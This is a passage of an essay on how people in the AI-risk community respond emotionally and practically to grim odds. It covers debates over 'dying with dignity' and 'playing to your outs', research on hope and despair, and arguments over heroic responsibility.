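Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, argues that people facing terrible odds can be honest about them and still aim to win. He borrows his approach from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind almost always loses if she only tries to limit her losses and make small gains. She should instead look for her "outs", the draws that would still let her win, whether she draws a card she needs or her opponent fails to draw one. Then she should play as if one of these will happen, even if it probably won't.

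Suppose a card player has thirty cards left in her deck, and two of them would win the game next turn if she attacks now. Defending would only delay her defeat. If she attacks, she wins one time in fifteen and otherwise loses at once. Attacking is clearly right, and she can see this without believing that she will draw a winning card. Ladish argues that good players admit to themselves that they will probably lose, and keep trying to win until the game is over.

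Ladish shares Yudkowsky's strategy and objects only to the mindset. "Dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death and stopped fighting. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about patients choosing to end their lives. "Playing to your outs" makes him think of somebody careful and engaged. Yudkowsky tells people not to focus their emotions on a goal they probably won't reach, but Ladish does, and says that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning.

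Bloom doubts that many people can give a plan very low odds and still be motivated by the chance that it will work. He suggests they may have quietly adopted a different goal, to play to their outs as well as possible, which amounts to dignity. An observer would find it hard to tell which goal they had. A chess player who fights on in a lost position would choose the same moves whether she wanted to win or to have played well.

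Several readers thought the card game analogy was misleading for another reason. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may be ruining other outs she hasn't noticed, and this will feel to her the same as playing to her outs.

She also needs to be sure that she is losing. One reader pointed out that if the next few turns might be less devastating than she fears, she will usually do better with ordinary sound moves. Suppose defending wins half the time if the opponent is bluffing and never otherwise, while attacking wins one time in fifteen either way. Defending is then better if the chance of a bluff is above about 13%. Ines thinks there is a 40% chance that things go well, so she has much more than that to protect, and a gamble that helps only if things go badly could easily ruin it.

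Ladish answered that finding outs was very hard, but no harder than finding ways to increase dignity. He said he knew of no outs and was working on things that an out might require. The essay already says that playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them, by searching for technical methods, exceptional researchers, or policies that would buy time. The advice is sensible, but it has little to do with the bold attack that the card game brings to mind. One critic said that people should drop the metaphor if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game.

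### Convenient assumptions and necessary work

In his post, Yudkowsky warns against a mistake that hopeful planners make. Someone notices that her plan will work only if some unlikely thing is true. She tells herself that everybody will die anyway if it isn't true, so she might as well assume it is. She then plans as if it were true and forgets how unlikely it was.

A hypothetical researcher has built a tool that checks an AI system's written reasoning for signs of a plot. She thinks there is a 2% chance that dangerous systems will always write their plans down honestly, in which case her tool would save everyone. She also thinks there is a 6% chance that humanity survives in some other way, mostly because governments slow the companies down. She decides to assume that the systems are honest, and tells a company that her tool makes its next system safe to build. Her tool adds at most two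 percentage points to the chance of survival, but if her assurance halves the chance of survival by other routes, it removes three. Her mistake was to think that everyone would die anyway if the assumption failed, when by her own estimate three-quarters of the chance of survival came from those other routes.

Such assumptions also accumulate. A plan that needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 10% chance, works one time in a thousand, even though each assumption may have felt like a small concession. The surprises Yudkowsky wants people to be ready for are seldom the ones they picked in advance, and someone who has been acting as if her assumption were true is badly placed to use a different surprise.

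Ladish agrees that this is a mistake and that talk of outs could encourage it. He contrasts it with working on something that any successful plan needs. Suppose survival requires a reliable way to check an AI's goals and a company willing to wait for the results. A researcher gives the checking method a 20% chance and the willing company a 10% chance, so she puts survival at 2%. If her work raises the chance of a checking method to 30%, survival rises to 3%. Her estimate already includes the 90% chance that the company won't wait, so she doesn't have to pretend it will, and her work does no damage if it doesn't.

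The difference is that the first researcher's advice does harm if the systems turn out to be dishonest, while the second researcher's work is merely wasted if the company won't wait. In practice the two cases can be hard to tell apart, because people are sometimes wrong about what any success would require. For example, if one person is certain that survival requires a treaty and another thinks a technical discovery would be enough, one of them is mistaken about which work is necessary.

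Bloom worries that Ladish's metaphor pushes people towards complete plans for victory, which are too hard to make robust. A Magic player who read a draft told him that playing to your outs might mean relying on a 10% chance and then an independent 30% chance, which is 3% overall. Bloom would prefer work that leaves humanity somewhat better placed in many possible futures, such as improving the tools for seeing inside AI systems, or at least talking to governments. He isn't confident about this, but it fits the arithmetic above, since work that helps in many futures needs fewer assumptions.

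### Whether dignity motivates people

A commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote the best-known refusal of Yudkowsky's proposal. AI_WAIFU could not adopt helping humanity "die with dignity" as a goal, whatever the odds or the best course of action, because emotionally it amounted to giving up. The commenter expected to fight harder for a wonderful future than for dignity and, if humanity did survive, didn't want to look back on having settled for dying well. AI_WAIFU also thought the attitude would probably make other people gloomy and useless.

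AI_WAIFU's refusal disputes the claim that the smaller aim still gets people to work. It doesn't dispute the estimate of the odds, as a colleague of Yudkowsky's noted in the thread. The colleague liked both the post and the refusal, and thought Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing touch with reality while AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing heart.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objected instead to the claim that both aims lead to the same plans. In a passage that Bloom quotes, he imagines his mother trapped in a vault and insists that searching for dignified plans is different from searching for plans that get her out. Under Yudkowsky's numerical definition, both searches should produce the same plan, since the most dignified plan is the one most likely to free her. But a son thinking in terms of "dignity" might settle for a plan that would look respectable afterwards,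 such as writing the bank a well-argued letter. Turner's objection is stronger the more the word makes him think about how he will look.

Bloom replied that the searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. When his wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't later think of something he could have tried. She survived. He wasn't sure whether his motive supported Yudkowsky's view or Turner's. Fear of regret probably led him to much the same efforts as wanting her to live, but it can also drive families to pay for useless treatments so that they can say they did something.

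Almost all the evidence on these questions is personal testimony, and the accounts conflict. One reader said that Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on coping with it. Another felt relief at no longer having to believe that everything would work out, and thought creativity came more easily without the pretence. Scammell and DivineMango quote the researcher John Wentworth, who is drawn to the problem because it is so hard, much as some people want to climb down a rickety ladder into a dark tunnel. Johannes Mayer, another writer in Bloom's collection, reports being at peace while working hard against a doom he believed he couldn't prevent, without redefining success. If his account is accurate, at least one person can work this way without expecting to succeed or adopting a smaller goal.

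These reports show that people differ, but they can't show how many people each attitude helps. Those who gave up and left rarely write essays about it, and nobody in the debate compared groups with different attitudes.

Psychologists have run controlled studies of a related question, whether near goals motivate people better than distant ones. In 1981 Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk worked with forty children who were poor at subtraction and didn't enjoy it. Three of the four groups taught themselves from a 42-page course over seven sessions. The experimenters suggested that one group finish six pages per session and that another finish all 42 pages by the end, and they gave the third no goal. The children with the near goal learned most, and became more confident and more interested in arithmetic. The distant goal had no detectable benefit.

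The experiment gives some support for small aims, but the whole course was within the children's reach and they could see when they had finished six pages, whereas nobody can see a hundredth of a bit. It gives Ines a better reason to aim to write two letters this week than to count the bits they add.

In a 2002 study, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed university graduates who were looking for work. Two years later, those who had expected to succeed had done better, while those who had often had positive fantasies about success had received fewer job offers and earned less. If the pattern holds for catastrophes, Yudkowsky is right that people have a motive to inflate their expectations, and Ladish's pleasure in imagining a glorious future may help him less than he thinks. But Oettingen and Mayer didn't assign anyone to expect success or daydream about it, so other differences between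 the graduates could explain some of the result, and a job search has far better odds than the ones in dispute.

Yudkowsky's colleague advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. The evidence doesn't support more specific advice. But whether an attitude keeps someone working is a fact about her, so it gives her no reason to change her estimate of the odds.

### What hope requires

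Part of the disagreement is about what "hope" means. Nardo uses it to mean believing that success is more likely than it is, which is a mistake. Philosophers generally use it for something that requires no false belief. On the standard account, hoping for something means wanting it and believing that it is possible but not certain. Ines can hope for survival if she thinks its chance is 40%, and she could still hope if she thought it was one in a million.

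The standard account explains why people can hope despite long odds, but it seems to leave something out. In *How We Hope* (2014), Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of an experimental drug. Both badly want it to cure them and believe the chance is below 1%. Bess's hope of a cure is her main reason for taking part, while Alan joins mostly to help future patients and hardly counts on the drug. If hope were only desire plus belief in a possibility, they would hope equally.

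Martin argues that Bess treats the small chance of a cure as good enough to permit her to imagine recovering, look forward to it and make some plans around it. She also treats her wish to be cured as a reason to do these things. Alan has the same estimate but doesn't treat it this way. Hope therefore involves two judgements, which have different standards. The estimate of the chance should follow the evidence. Whether the chance is good enough to permit hopeful thoughts and plans is a practical question that depends on how they affect the person's life.

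On this account, hope can be rational at very low odds. Bess makes no mistake as long as she keeps her estimate below 1% and still writes her will, but she would be making one if hope made her so sure of getting well soon that she refused pain relief. Hope doesn't become irrational at any particular probability, but the practical question gets harder as the chance shrinks. Imagining a future that has a one-in-a-million chance takes an evening, whereas arranging one's whole life around it means giving up a great deal.

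A large expected value can justify work that is unlikely to succeed, as *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues, but a person can accept that calculation without feeling hopeful.

Philip Pettit's "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004) gives a more demanding account of hope. A person with substantial hope, in his view, resolves to act as if the thing she wants were more likely than she believes, because constant attention to the odds would paralyse her. This comes close to the mistake of planning as if a convenient assumption were true. It can still be harmless if the pretence affects how hard she tries but not which plan she chooses. A surgeon may tell a family that the patient will probably die, then operate with the concentration of someone who expects him to live. If the same pretence led her to tell them to stay at home because everything would be fine, they would miss the chance to say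 goodbye.

### Despair

Despair involves more than believing that the odds are bad. A person who despairs of avoiding a disaster believes it is very likely or certain, suffers at the thought of losing so much, and typically undergoes a change in motivation, often no longer wanting to try. A person can have some of these features without the others. Yudkowsky has the belief but went on working, and a depressed person may lose the will to act when the odds are quite good.

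In "Climate Change: Against Despair" (2014), Catriona McKinnon argues against the despair of people who lose hope because they think that cutting their own emissions has no effect, or that they are unable to make a difference by doing so. She argues that both judgements are unsound and adds that hope helps people to act effectively. Hope requires only that success be possible, so a person who moves from "this will probably make no difference" to "this can't make a difference" gives up hope that her evidence allows her to keep.

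The argument applies only partly to AI. Climate campaigners who miss their target can still prevent some of the damage, but human extinction can't be partly prevented. McKinnon's point about effectiveness gives Ines a reason to cultivate hope, since it would make her a better campaigner, but it isn't evidence that her campaign will succeed. If an asteroid were going to strike within the hour, a person who believed that nothing would stop it would be right. McKinnon's argument would not oblige her to spend the hour on prevention, and she would do better to spend it with her family.

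Pessimism can also be comforting, though wishful thinking gets most of the attention in this debate. Bloom (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, reports feeling pressure to raise his estimate of doom because uncertainty is harder to bear than a settled answer. People often prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad. Bad news also hurts less when you had no hope to lose. Bloom thinks doom is very likely, but says he doesn't know enough to rule out a 3% or 5% chance of a good outcome. He adds that depression makes all of a person's predictions gloomier, so someone who feels hopeless should be suspicious of a sudden rise in her estimate of doom.

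The argument for a smaller aim doesn't address this temptation, since a person who no longer needs to expect victory may exaggerate the danger just as easily. Honest belief requires neither exaggerating the danger nor understating it, so Ines should be as wary of raising her estimate from 60% to 95% after a bad week as of lowering it to 20% after a cheerful one.

### Whether mood should follow the odds

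Even if Ines has her estimate right, Nate Soares thinks she shouldn't feel as bad as it seems to warrant. He says that many people act as if they had an internal gauge of grimness that they must keep in line with the state of the world. An earthquake abroad makes them a little grimmer, and they feel guilty if they don't stay grim for long enough.

Soares objects that such a gauge has perhaps seven settings, or twelve at best, while the world contains billions of people and could have an enormous future. If the gauge tracked all that, it would either stay at the maximum for life or swing in response to events unrelated to the person's day. He thinks grimness is useful for buckling down when the work at hand gets hard, and that people should let it go when they can rest. A person can look at the worst things in the world, be filled with cold resolve, and then enjoy an afternoon picnic.

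Scammell and DivineMango quote Turner making a similar point. He assumes that the expected future is sad and horrible, and asks which theorem about ideal agents requires him to be glum about it. They also cite an opposing tradition that includes an older essay by Yudkowsky. He wrote that when something terrible happens, he doesn't look for false consolations to escape his sadness, and that feeling sad is rational.

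Soares judges an emotion by whether it is useful, while the standard in the older essay is whether it fits the facts. Grief at the likely death of everyone fits the facts, but a fitting emotion doesn't have to fill every hour. A widow who laughs at a joke a month after the funeral hasn't made a mistake about her husband's death. Soares is right about how much grimness is useful in a day, but his advice would be wrong if it led someone to think the loss wasn't sad.

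In his *Slow Guide*, Bloom compares his situation to having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but small number of years left, except that the patient is everybody, including his infant daughter. He accepts two ways of changing an unpleasant emotion: making one's beliefs truer, and changing the reality that caused the emotion. He rejects making one's beliefs less true, or shifting attention in ways that make one worse at dealing with the problem.

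The rule explains why it matters how Ines stops feeling afraid. Her relief is legitimate if she rereads the evidence and finds that she had misunderstood a survey, but not if she decides that the companies must surely have a secret plan. A picnic is fine, because Bloom accepts that some shifts of attention are good, but arranging her life so that she never thinks about AI would break the rule. He doesn't say exactly where the line is. He thinks people should spend some but not all of their time looking at doom, and that most spend far too little. Since he expects to get the balance wrong, he prefers to look too much.

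Many emotions can't be changed by either legitimate method. Bloom's answer, adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, is to stop struggling against them. This means admitting that the feeling is tolerable and that getting rid of it needn't take priority over everything else, but it doesn't mean accepting the situation. He says that when he lets the dread stay, it often recedes by itself, and that he can enjoy a meal or an hour with his daughter even when it doesn't. When he is desperate to escape a feeling, he is pushed into acting before he has asked whether the act would help.

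A writer called Sarah tests the rule in an essay that Bloom's collection discusses. She describes living in a slow world, where an idle day doesn't matter because there will always be more, and a fast world, in which only a few years remain. She can bear the fast world for minutes or hours at a time. She calls her life in the slow world a form of denial, but still recommends that people who work on AI risk live there and only work in the fast one. Bloom thinks this is good if she puts the fear aside for blocks of time, but bad if she is always trying to avoid it. This distinction seems right, because someone who puts a fear aside until Monday can still take it into account when she has to make a decision.

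The rule also applies to panic, which Bloom discusses through an essay by Valentine. The body's emergency response prepares a person to act within minutes. Valentine argues that if rushing about in the next few minutes won't help, someone in that state is misperceiving her situation. Calming down would then be a legitimate change, since it corrects something like a false belief about timing. Valentine also claims that there is basically no point in anyone working on AI risk before facing the pain behind this reaction. Critics replied that people can do good work while still learning to manage their fear, and several said they felt nothing like the terror he described, even though they expected AI to wipe out humanity.

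### Deciding to stay sane

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. In December 2025 he gave a long answer in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which he didn't expect to help many people. His oldest method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he doesn't want to be one. He also refuses to make the catastrophe a story about himself. He describes a person who had expected to build a human-level AI, talked to him, and then began agonising over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because he thought the person had found a new way to be the subject of the story, not because the person hadn't been close to building one.

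Yudkowsky's third method is to decide to stay sane. He compares it to a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed, in which he pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the image turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He doesn't tell himself that he is more likely to get up than his past mornings suggest, because that would mean believing something for its usefulness. Similarly, he chooses not to plan on breaking down when bad news comes. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be natural may bring one on.

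Distinguishing plans from predictions would also help with hope. Ines can plan to write to her member of parliament every month, and picture herself doing it, without predicting that the letters will work. Pettit's surgeon does something similar when she concentrates fully on an operation that may fail.

The method has limits. Yudkowsky says that people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry may not be able to think their way out of it, and that medication, where it works, is probably easier and faster. But he calls going mad because the world is ending a "skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn to avoid it, not that they should feel ashamed if they can't yet. He has no evidence beyond his own case. Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the essay, reported that similar advice had helped him notice that he could choose not to be melodramatic.

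Kaj Sotala raised the best objection in the replies. He worried less that people would do obviously crazy things than that they would no longer know what a sane response was. Someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world doesn't know what to do with her life if the world won't last. She needs to know what to do as well as what to avoid. Another commenter offered a minimal plan, which was to stay still and die quietly. That is at least better than going crazy, and she can replace it as soon as she thinks of something better.

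Another reader found this too low a bar. On this reader's view, sanity means taking in the new situation and continuing to act in ways that make sense in it, and a person can fail at that while looking calm. The reader suspected that Yudkowsky's contempt for the journalists was an example. He admits that some of them had become worried themselves, and a worried journalist might have been an opportunity to inform the public. Dismissing her would keep him calm but work against something he wanted. Under Bloom's rule, that would be an illegitimate way to stay calm, if it happened, because it shifts attention away from a chance to change the reality.

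## Heroic responsibility

A person can be honest about terrible odds, stay calm, and still leave the work to somebody else. Yudkowsky wrote against this in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction he serialized online from 2010 to 2015. In chapter 75, Harry and Hermione argue about bullies who have beaten up a classmate named Hannah. Hermione thinks the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall, a senior teacher, and let her handle it. Harry replies that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do.

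He calls his alternative heroic responsibility, which means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". Even if you tell McGonagall, you are still the one responsible. Following the school rules is no excuse, and neither is trying your best. A heroine's job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe. LessWrong's reference page, *Heroic Responsibility*, summarizes this as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of that responsibility onto other people.

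### Cause, blame and role

Suppose a software update switches the units on a hospital doctor's screen, and he orders ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. He causes the danger, but he isn't to blame for it if he had no way of noticing the switch. Ines, a pharmacist at the hospital, didn't cause the error, but it's her job to catch it. She spots it, phones the ward and leaves a message with a clerk.

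She may have done her job by the usual standard, but by Harry's she is responsible for whether the patient swallows the tablets, so she rings again and, if nobody answers, walks to the ward. She would be just as responsible if it were her day off and she had only glimpsed the order over a colleague's shoulder.

Harry's idea is that a task stays yours until it is done, and that you are at fault if it isn't. Someone could accept the first claim without the second. If Ines treats the patient's safety as her task throughout but reaches the ward a minute too late, few people would call his death her fault.

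### Why "I told the teacher" may not be enough

The case for heroic responsibility starts from the idea that if everyone can pass a responsibility on, no one may take it. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested something close to this in 1968. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and each heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only witness, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others had also heard it.

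This is weaker support than it looks. If five witnesses each had an independent 31% chance of helping, somebody would help about 84% of the time, so the victim would be nearly as likely to get help as with a single witness. A 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present. But people in a street can see whether anybody has stepped in, while Ines can't easily see whether anyone has taken charge of preventing an AI catastrophe, so it is much less safe for her to assume that somebody has.

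The second premise is that institutions fail, and the person who notices may have no official duty to act. In the 1890s E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company, saw that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back full of rubber. He worked out that somebody was taking the rubber by force and later campaigned against it, though his job required none of this.

Reporting a wrong to the right people may also achieve nothing. In 2001 an assistant football coach at Penn State University told his superiors that he had seen a former coach sexually abusing a boy. University officials did not tell the police, and the police did not arrest the former coach until 2011.

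In a LessWrong discussion, a critic of heroic responsibility drew a different lesson from the Penn State case. The critic thought that the assistant coach already felt responsible, as any decent person would, but lacked a sense of when the system would fail. Organisations rarely act against members their leaders respect. But most of the time, the system has better information, training and resources than the person who wants to go around it. Someone who tries to fix broken equipment or a timetable clash herself will usually do worse than the people whose job it is.

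The critic is right that a sense of duty doesn't tell you when to distrust an institution. But someone who thinks her duty ended with the report has no reason to check whether the report worked, so she is unlikely to find out if the institution failed. The critic's plan for Harry was to tell McGonagall, watch whether the bullying stopped, and escalate if it didn't. A defender called this plan an excellent example of heroic responsibility, and better than what Harry did in the story. With only the usual kind of responsibility, Harry would have stopped after telling McGonagall. Institutional failure is therefore a good reason to follow up, but a much weaker reason to act alone.

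The last premise is that "I tried" describes effort, not results. In *Star Wars*, Yoda says that there is no "try". Yudkowsky writes in his 2008 essay *Trying to Try* that he once thought this line was foolish, since nobody can simply choose to succeed, but came to think that it describes a real mistake. Someone who sets out to try has a different goal from someone who sets out to succeed, and can reach it by making enough effort to satisfy herself and anyone watching.

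Yudkowsky later gave an example from his own life. His partner, Brienne, became depressed in winter, and the light boxes sold for the condition were too weak for her. She went to Chile for the season, and he ordered 25 LED spotlights to build her an artificial sky before she came back. He knew of a very wealthy person with the same condition who had tried a few weeks in the Southern Hemisphere but had never built anything brighter than the usual boxes. Yudkowsky supposed that, on some level, this person felt they had done enough. Another reader said that painting the ceiling light blue, on a sleep researcher's advice, had basically cured their own case. If so, it makes sense to keep looking for a solution, which may take less effort than the last attempt.

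The argument is about what to aim at before acting, and it doesn't show that "I tried" is a bad answer afterwards. A person can aim at a result and still be judged by the choice they made. The river warden who woke the village chose correctly on the evidence he had, and he is blameless even though an old man died on the path. But if he had aimed only to be able to say he had warned people, he might have rung the bell once and gone back to bed.

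### A nurse and her patient

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg was working as a nurse when she wrote "A discussion of heroic responsibility" in October 2014. She had absorbed the idea but wasn't sure it suited her job. She quotes a passage in which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes hospital work as so finely divided that hardly anyone involved in a patient's care understands all of it. A specialist orders a scan without knowing how it is done, a technician performs it with only a vague idea why, and a pharmacist sets the dose of a drug for a patient he has barely heard of, yet somehow the patient improves. Alexander thought that part of training as a doctor was accepting that he would be, at best, a well-functioning gear.

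In the discussion below the essay, she described a patient who tested this. He weighed 600 pounds and had heart failure, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. The drugs for removing it had stopped working, and a higher dose could destroy his failing kidneys. Normally the doctor would have put him on a ventilator around the third day. For this man, that probably meant six months in hospital with a tube in his throat, so the doctor put it off. Dialysis would have removed the fluid, but he had to lie still for it, and he was delirious. Sedatives would have calmed him but weakened his breathing, so he would have needed the ventilator anyway.

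The patient struggled for breath for five days and then went onto the ventilator. Dixon-Luinenburg thought she and the doctor disagreed mainly about values. To the doctor, ventilation on Monday and on Thursday were much the same. She thought Thursday was far worse, because it meant several more days of pain and confusion. She was with the patient for twelve hours a day, while the doctor saw him for about five minutes. She kept hoping to find an option that no one had thought of, but she couldn't.

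If the patient's suffering was "always her fault", she was at fault for five days during which every option she knew of was bad. Blaming her wouldn't have helped her find a better one. She also couldn't have put the patient on the ventilator herself. The doctor had a good reason to wait, and another reader suggested that long experience might have made the doctor better at weighing a few bad days against months of invasive treatment.

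But she knew what the other twelve hours were like, and the doctor didn't. Harry's rule, taken as a task, would require her to make sure that the decision took this into account. She could write down how often the patient cried out, ask the doctor to stay for half an hour, or ask whether a specialist in pain relief had seen him. If the doctor still preferred to wait, she would have done something useful without doing his job for him. Hospitals already allow for part of this. She mentioned that nurses often suggest treatments to doctors and may refuse to give one they think is unsafe, and that pharmacists call to question orders that look wrong.

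Several readers thought that a workplace full of heroes would be worse than one full of gears. One described a new programmer who wants to save a project by switching it to another programming language, with no idea how much work that would take. He believes he is the only responsible person on the team, and hasn't noticed that its leader spent the weekend fixing other people's bugs. Dixon-Luinenburg replied that this wasn't her failing, since she tended to be underconfident and often asked for help. Another reader argued that if everyone is responsible for everything, nobody can be held to account. If Alice makes a mistake, Bob, Carol and Dan are also to blame for not stopping her.

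A defender can answer that a hero cares about results, so if clear roles produce better results, she will protect them. This version of heroic responsibility is much less dramatic than the one in Harry's speech. It sometimes requires letting a colleague make a mistake, because interrupting would do more damage. It also allows you to delegate a task, provided you still care how it turns out. This answers the worry about accountability, since Alice can keep her role and be blamed for her mistake while Bob still feels bound to point it out.

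Dixon-Luinenburg thought she would probably leave nursing for work with more influence. She also observed that somebody will be Canada's minister of health, and that a minister who took heroic responsibility for the whole system might do good. She decided not to recommend the idea to her fellow nurses because she predicted they would either think she had a low opinion of them and carry on as before, or accept it and burn out. It bothered her to hold a value she couldn't pass on to good colleagues.

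### Anxiety and burnout

The critic who raised the Penn State case had an anxiety disorder, and estimated that 10–18% of adults have one. Many of them struggle to stop blaming themselves for events they can't control. Telling such a person that everything is always her fault gives her no guidance, because she already believes it. A defender replied that most people think harder about a problem when failure will be their fault, but admitted he might be assuming that other people's minds work like his.

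Someone else with a history of anxiety came to the opposite conclusion. They had found Hermione's attitude unbearable because trusting institutions to deal with problems led to constant disappointment. It helped them to learn to treat institutions as one source of power among others, and to see taking on too much as irresponsible too.

One sceptic predicted that 99% of average people who adopted heroic responsibility would quit within a year, but this was a guess, and nobody in the debate offered a measurement. A more useful remark was that burnout depends on the kind of goal. Something has to be invented only once, so an inventor may manage months of extreme effort without burning out. But patients keep arriving, and a nurse who works a 24-hour shift because a patient needs her will find another patient there the next day. Preventing an AI catastrophe may take decades, which makes it more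 like nursing than its urgency suggests.

Effective altruists had a similar argument in 2025, after one of them urged the organisers of student groups to take on more heroic responsibility. He said that early on in the movement he had felt so guilty about the lives he could have saved that he sometimes compared himself to a serial killer. He had since learned, partly through meditation, to be motivated by compassion and enjoyment. He still thought people in the movement worried too much about mistakes and too little about the good they never attempted.

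A critic replied that the attitude had a poor record, even leaving aside FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist and went to prison for fraud. The critic argued that if a hundred people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it. If each takes responsibility for the whole problem, takes on too much and solves only 0.01% of it, together they solve 1%. The critic also thought that such people cut corners, undervalue dull work such as management and maintenance, and leave useful jobs that don't solve everything.

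The speaker said he knew of nobody who had left a useful job for that reason. He thought people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility, though this harm is harder to see because it consists of things that never happen. He thought the disagreement depended partly on how well things will go by default, and partly on whether doing good is easier than doing harm by accident. The critic agreed that the world would be better if people in general took more responsibility, but said the warning was meant for effective altruists, who already take on a lot. Advice to try harder may therefore suit most people but not the few who are eager to hear it.

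### Long shots, and whether "ought" implies "can"

Harry's rule also puts pressure on a person's beliefs. If failure is never excusable, "I can't solve this" becomes shameful to think, and a plan that might work becomes very attractive. The same critic described people who tell themselves a bet is worth taking if it has even a 1% chance of working, when the true chance is 0.0001%. The true chance is ten thousand times smaller, but nobody can feel the difference. Yudkowsky proposed dignity partly so that people wouldn't need to expect victory. Treating heroic responsibility as a rule about fault makes them need to expect it again, because they are to blame unless they win.

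Many philosophers think the rule fails for a more basic reason, which is that a person can be obliged to do something only if she is able to do it ("ought" implies "can"). A man with no boat who can't swim has no duty to reach a child drowning a mile out, and it would be unfair to blame him for staying on the beach. On this view, if Ines can't prevent an AI catastrophe, she has no duty to do so.

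A defender can accept the principle and say that people decide too soon that they can't. This reply is possible because "can" has more than one sense. Suppose a patient will die in ten minutes unless he gets an antidote, which is locked in a safe with a four-digit code that the nurse doesn't know. She can open the safe in the sense that she is physically able to press the right keys, but in the more usual sense she can't, because she doesn't know which keys those are. If she tried one code every five seconds, she would get through 120 of the 10,000 possible codes and have a 1.2% chance of success.

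She doesn't know the code, so it would be absurd to blame her for pressing the wrong keys. But she can still ring the person who set it, send a colleague to another ward for the antidote, or find a crowbar, and try codes only if those fail. Her duty is to take the best step she can, given what she knows. If she does that and the patient dies, she is not at fault.

The principle therefore rules out a literal duty to succeed no matter what, but it leaves a demanding duty to find out what one can do. The man on the beach who can't swim must still call for a lifeguard if one is within shouting distance.

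### Villains have it too

The objections so far concern what heroic responsibility does to well-meaning people. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, posted in November 2025 by a writer using the name Dumbledore's Army, argues that people with bad goals can take it too. The villain in a James Bond film doesn't wait for permission to overthrow the world order or let disapproval stop him. Martin Luther King could have decided that leading a national movement wasn't the job of one minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his job. Neighbours determined to block new housing may have this attitude as much as the people campaigning for it. The post concludes that before you cheer someone on for doing whatever it takes, you should ask whether the goal is right.

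One reader replied that trying hard to do what one believes is right is still a sign of moral strength, whatever a person's other failings. The same reader added that people are also to blame if they don't take care to be right about their goals.

The argument clearly succeeds against determination, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. It is less clear that bin Laden held himself answerable for everything that happened. Under Harry's rule, *whatever* happens is your fault, and that should include the deaths of the people in the way. A gangster who ignores his victims is determined, but he isn't taking responsibility in this sense. A fanatic could be, if he counts every death and believes that God or history requires it, because the rule doesn't include a way to judge whether he is wrong.

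In 2012 a commenter warned that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone else, since destroying is easier than helping. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written for LessWrong, extended the point to people with good values and biased beliefs. He argued that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent attitude that did not come from Yudkowsky, was contributing to the race between AI companies to build superintelligence. He said that each company says or thinks it is justified because it is trying to save the world, and that together they force the change on humanity without its consent. Dai added that the idea would seem to justify, or even require, Sam Altman's fight against OpenAI's board when it tried to dismiss him in 2023, if he believed the board was obstructing his mission.

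Dai thought heroic responsibility might make sense if people could easily overcome their biases. Since they can't, societies limit the damage with consent, boards, courts and separated powers. Someone who must get the job done no matter what has a reason to ignore all these safeguards, and she makes it harder to criticise others who ignore them. So spreading the idea seemed irresponsible to him.

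Defenders replied that the companies' leaders don't fit the description. One argued that people like Altman want power first, while a person moved by responsibility turns down power and prestige that don't serve her purpose, makes sacrifices for ethical reasons, and sticks with a problem long after it stops being fashionable. This defender also distinguished narrow power from open-ended power. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false, could affect one thing enormously and little else. A billion dollars can buy almost anything, so it attracts flatterers and schemers who distort its owner's judgement.

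Another defender noted that Yudkowsky has written a lot about keeping moral rules when the stakes are high. On this reading, heroic responsibility obliges you to win without breaking those rules or fooling yourself. Starting a company to join a race that you expect to end in disaster would be close to the opposite of heroic responsibility. A chief executive who uses legal and honest means to resist dismissal is doing something ordinary that needs no special theory.

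In reply to some of this, Dai asked how anybody could tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference matters if power corrupts most people in the end. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who invented the phrase, had originally proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. Dai argued that if Yudkowsky misapplied his own idea, others will too. When someone suggested combining heroic responsibility with a rule against acts that a significant group would regard as very harmful, Dai replied that this was untried, while boards and courts already exist. The other person doubted that such safeguards make much difference with AI.

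It is hard to establish how much the attitude contributed to the race, because the companies also had ordinary reasons to compete, above all money. Dai's argument about misuse doesn't depend on that history. A rule of "no excuses" and "whatever it takes" will appeal to ambitious people, who will remember the slogan better than the conditions that defenders attach to it. Harry mentions no such conditions in his speech, and he dismisses the school rules as an excuse. A person can also be sincere, keep every moral rule she recognises, and still do harm because she is wrong about the facts. The danger grows when many people can each act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

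### When success is not expected

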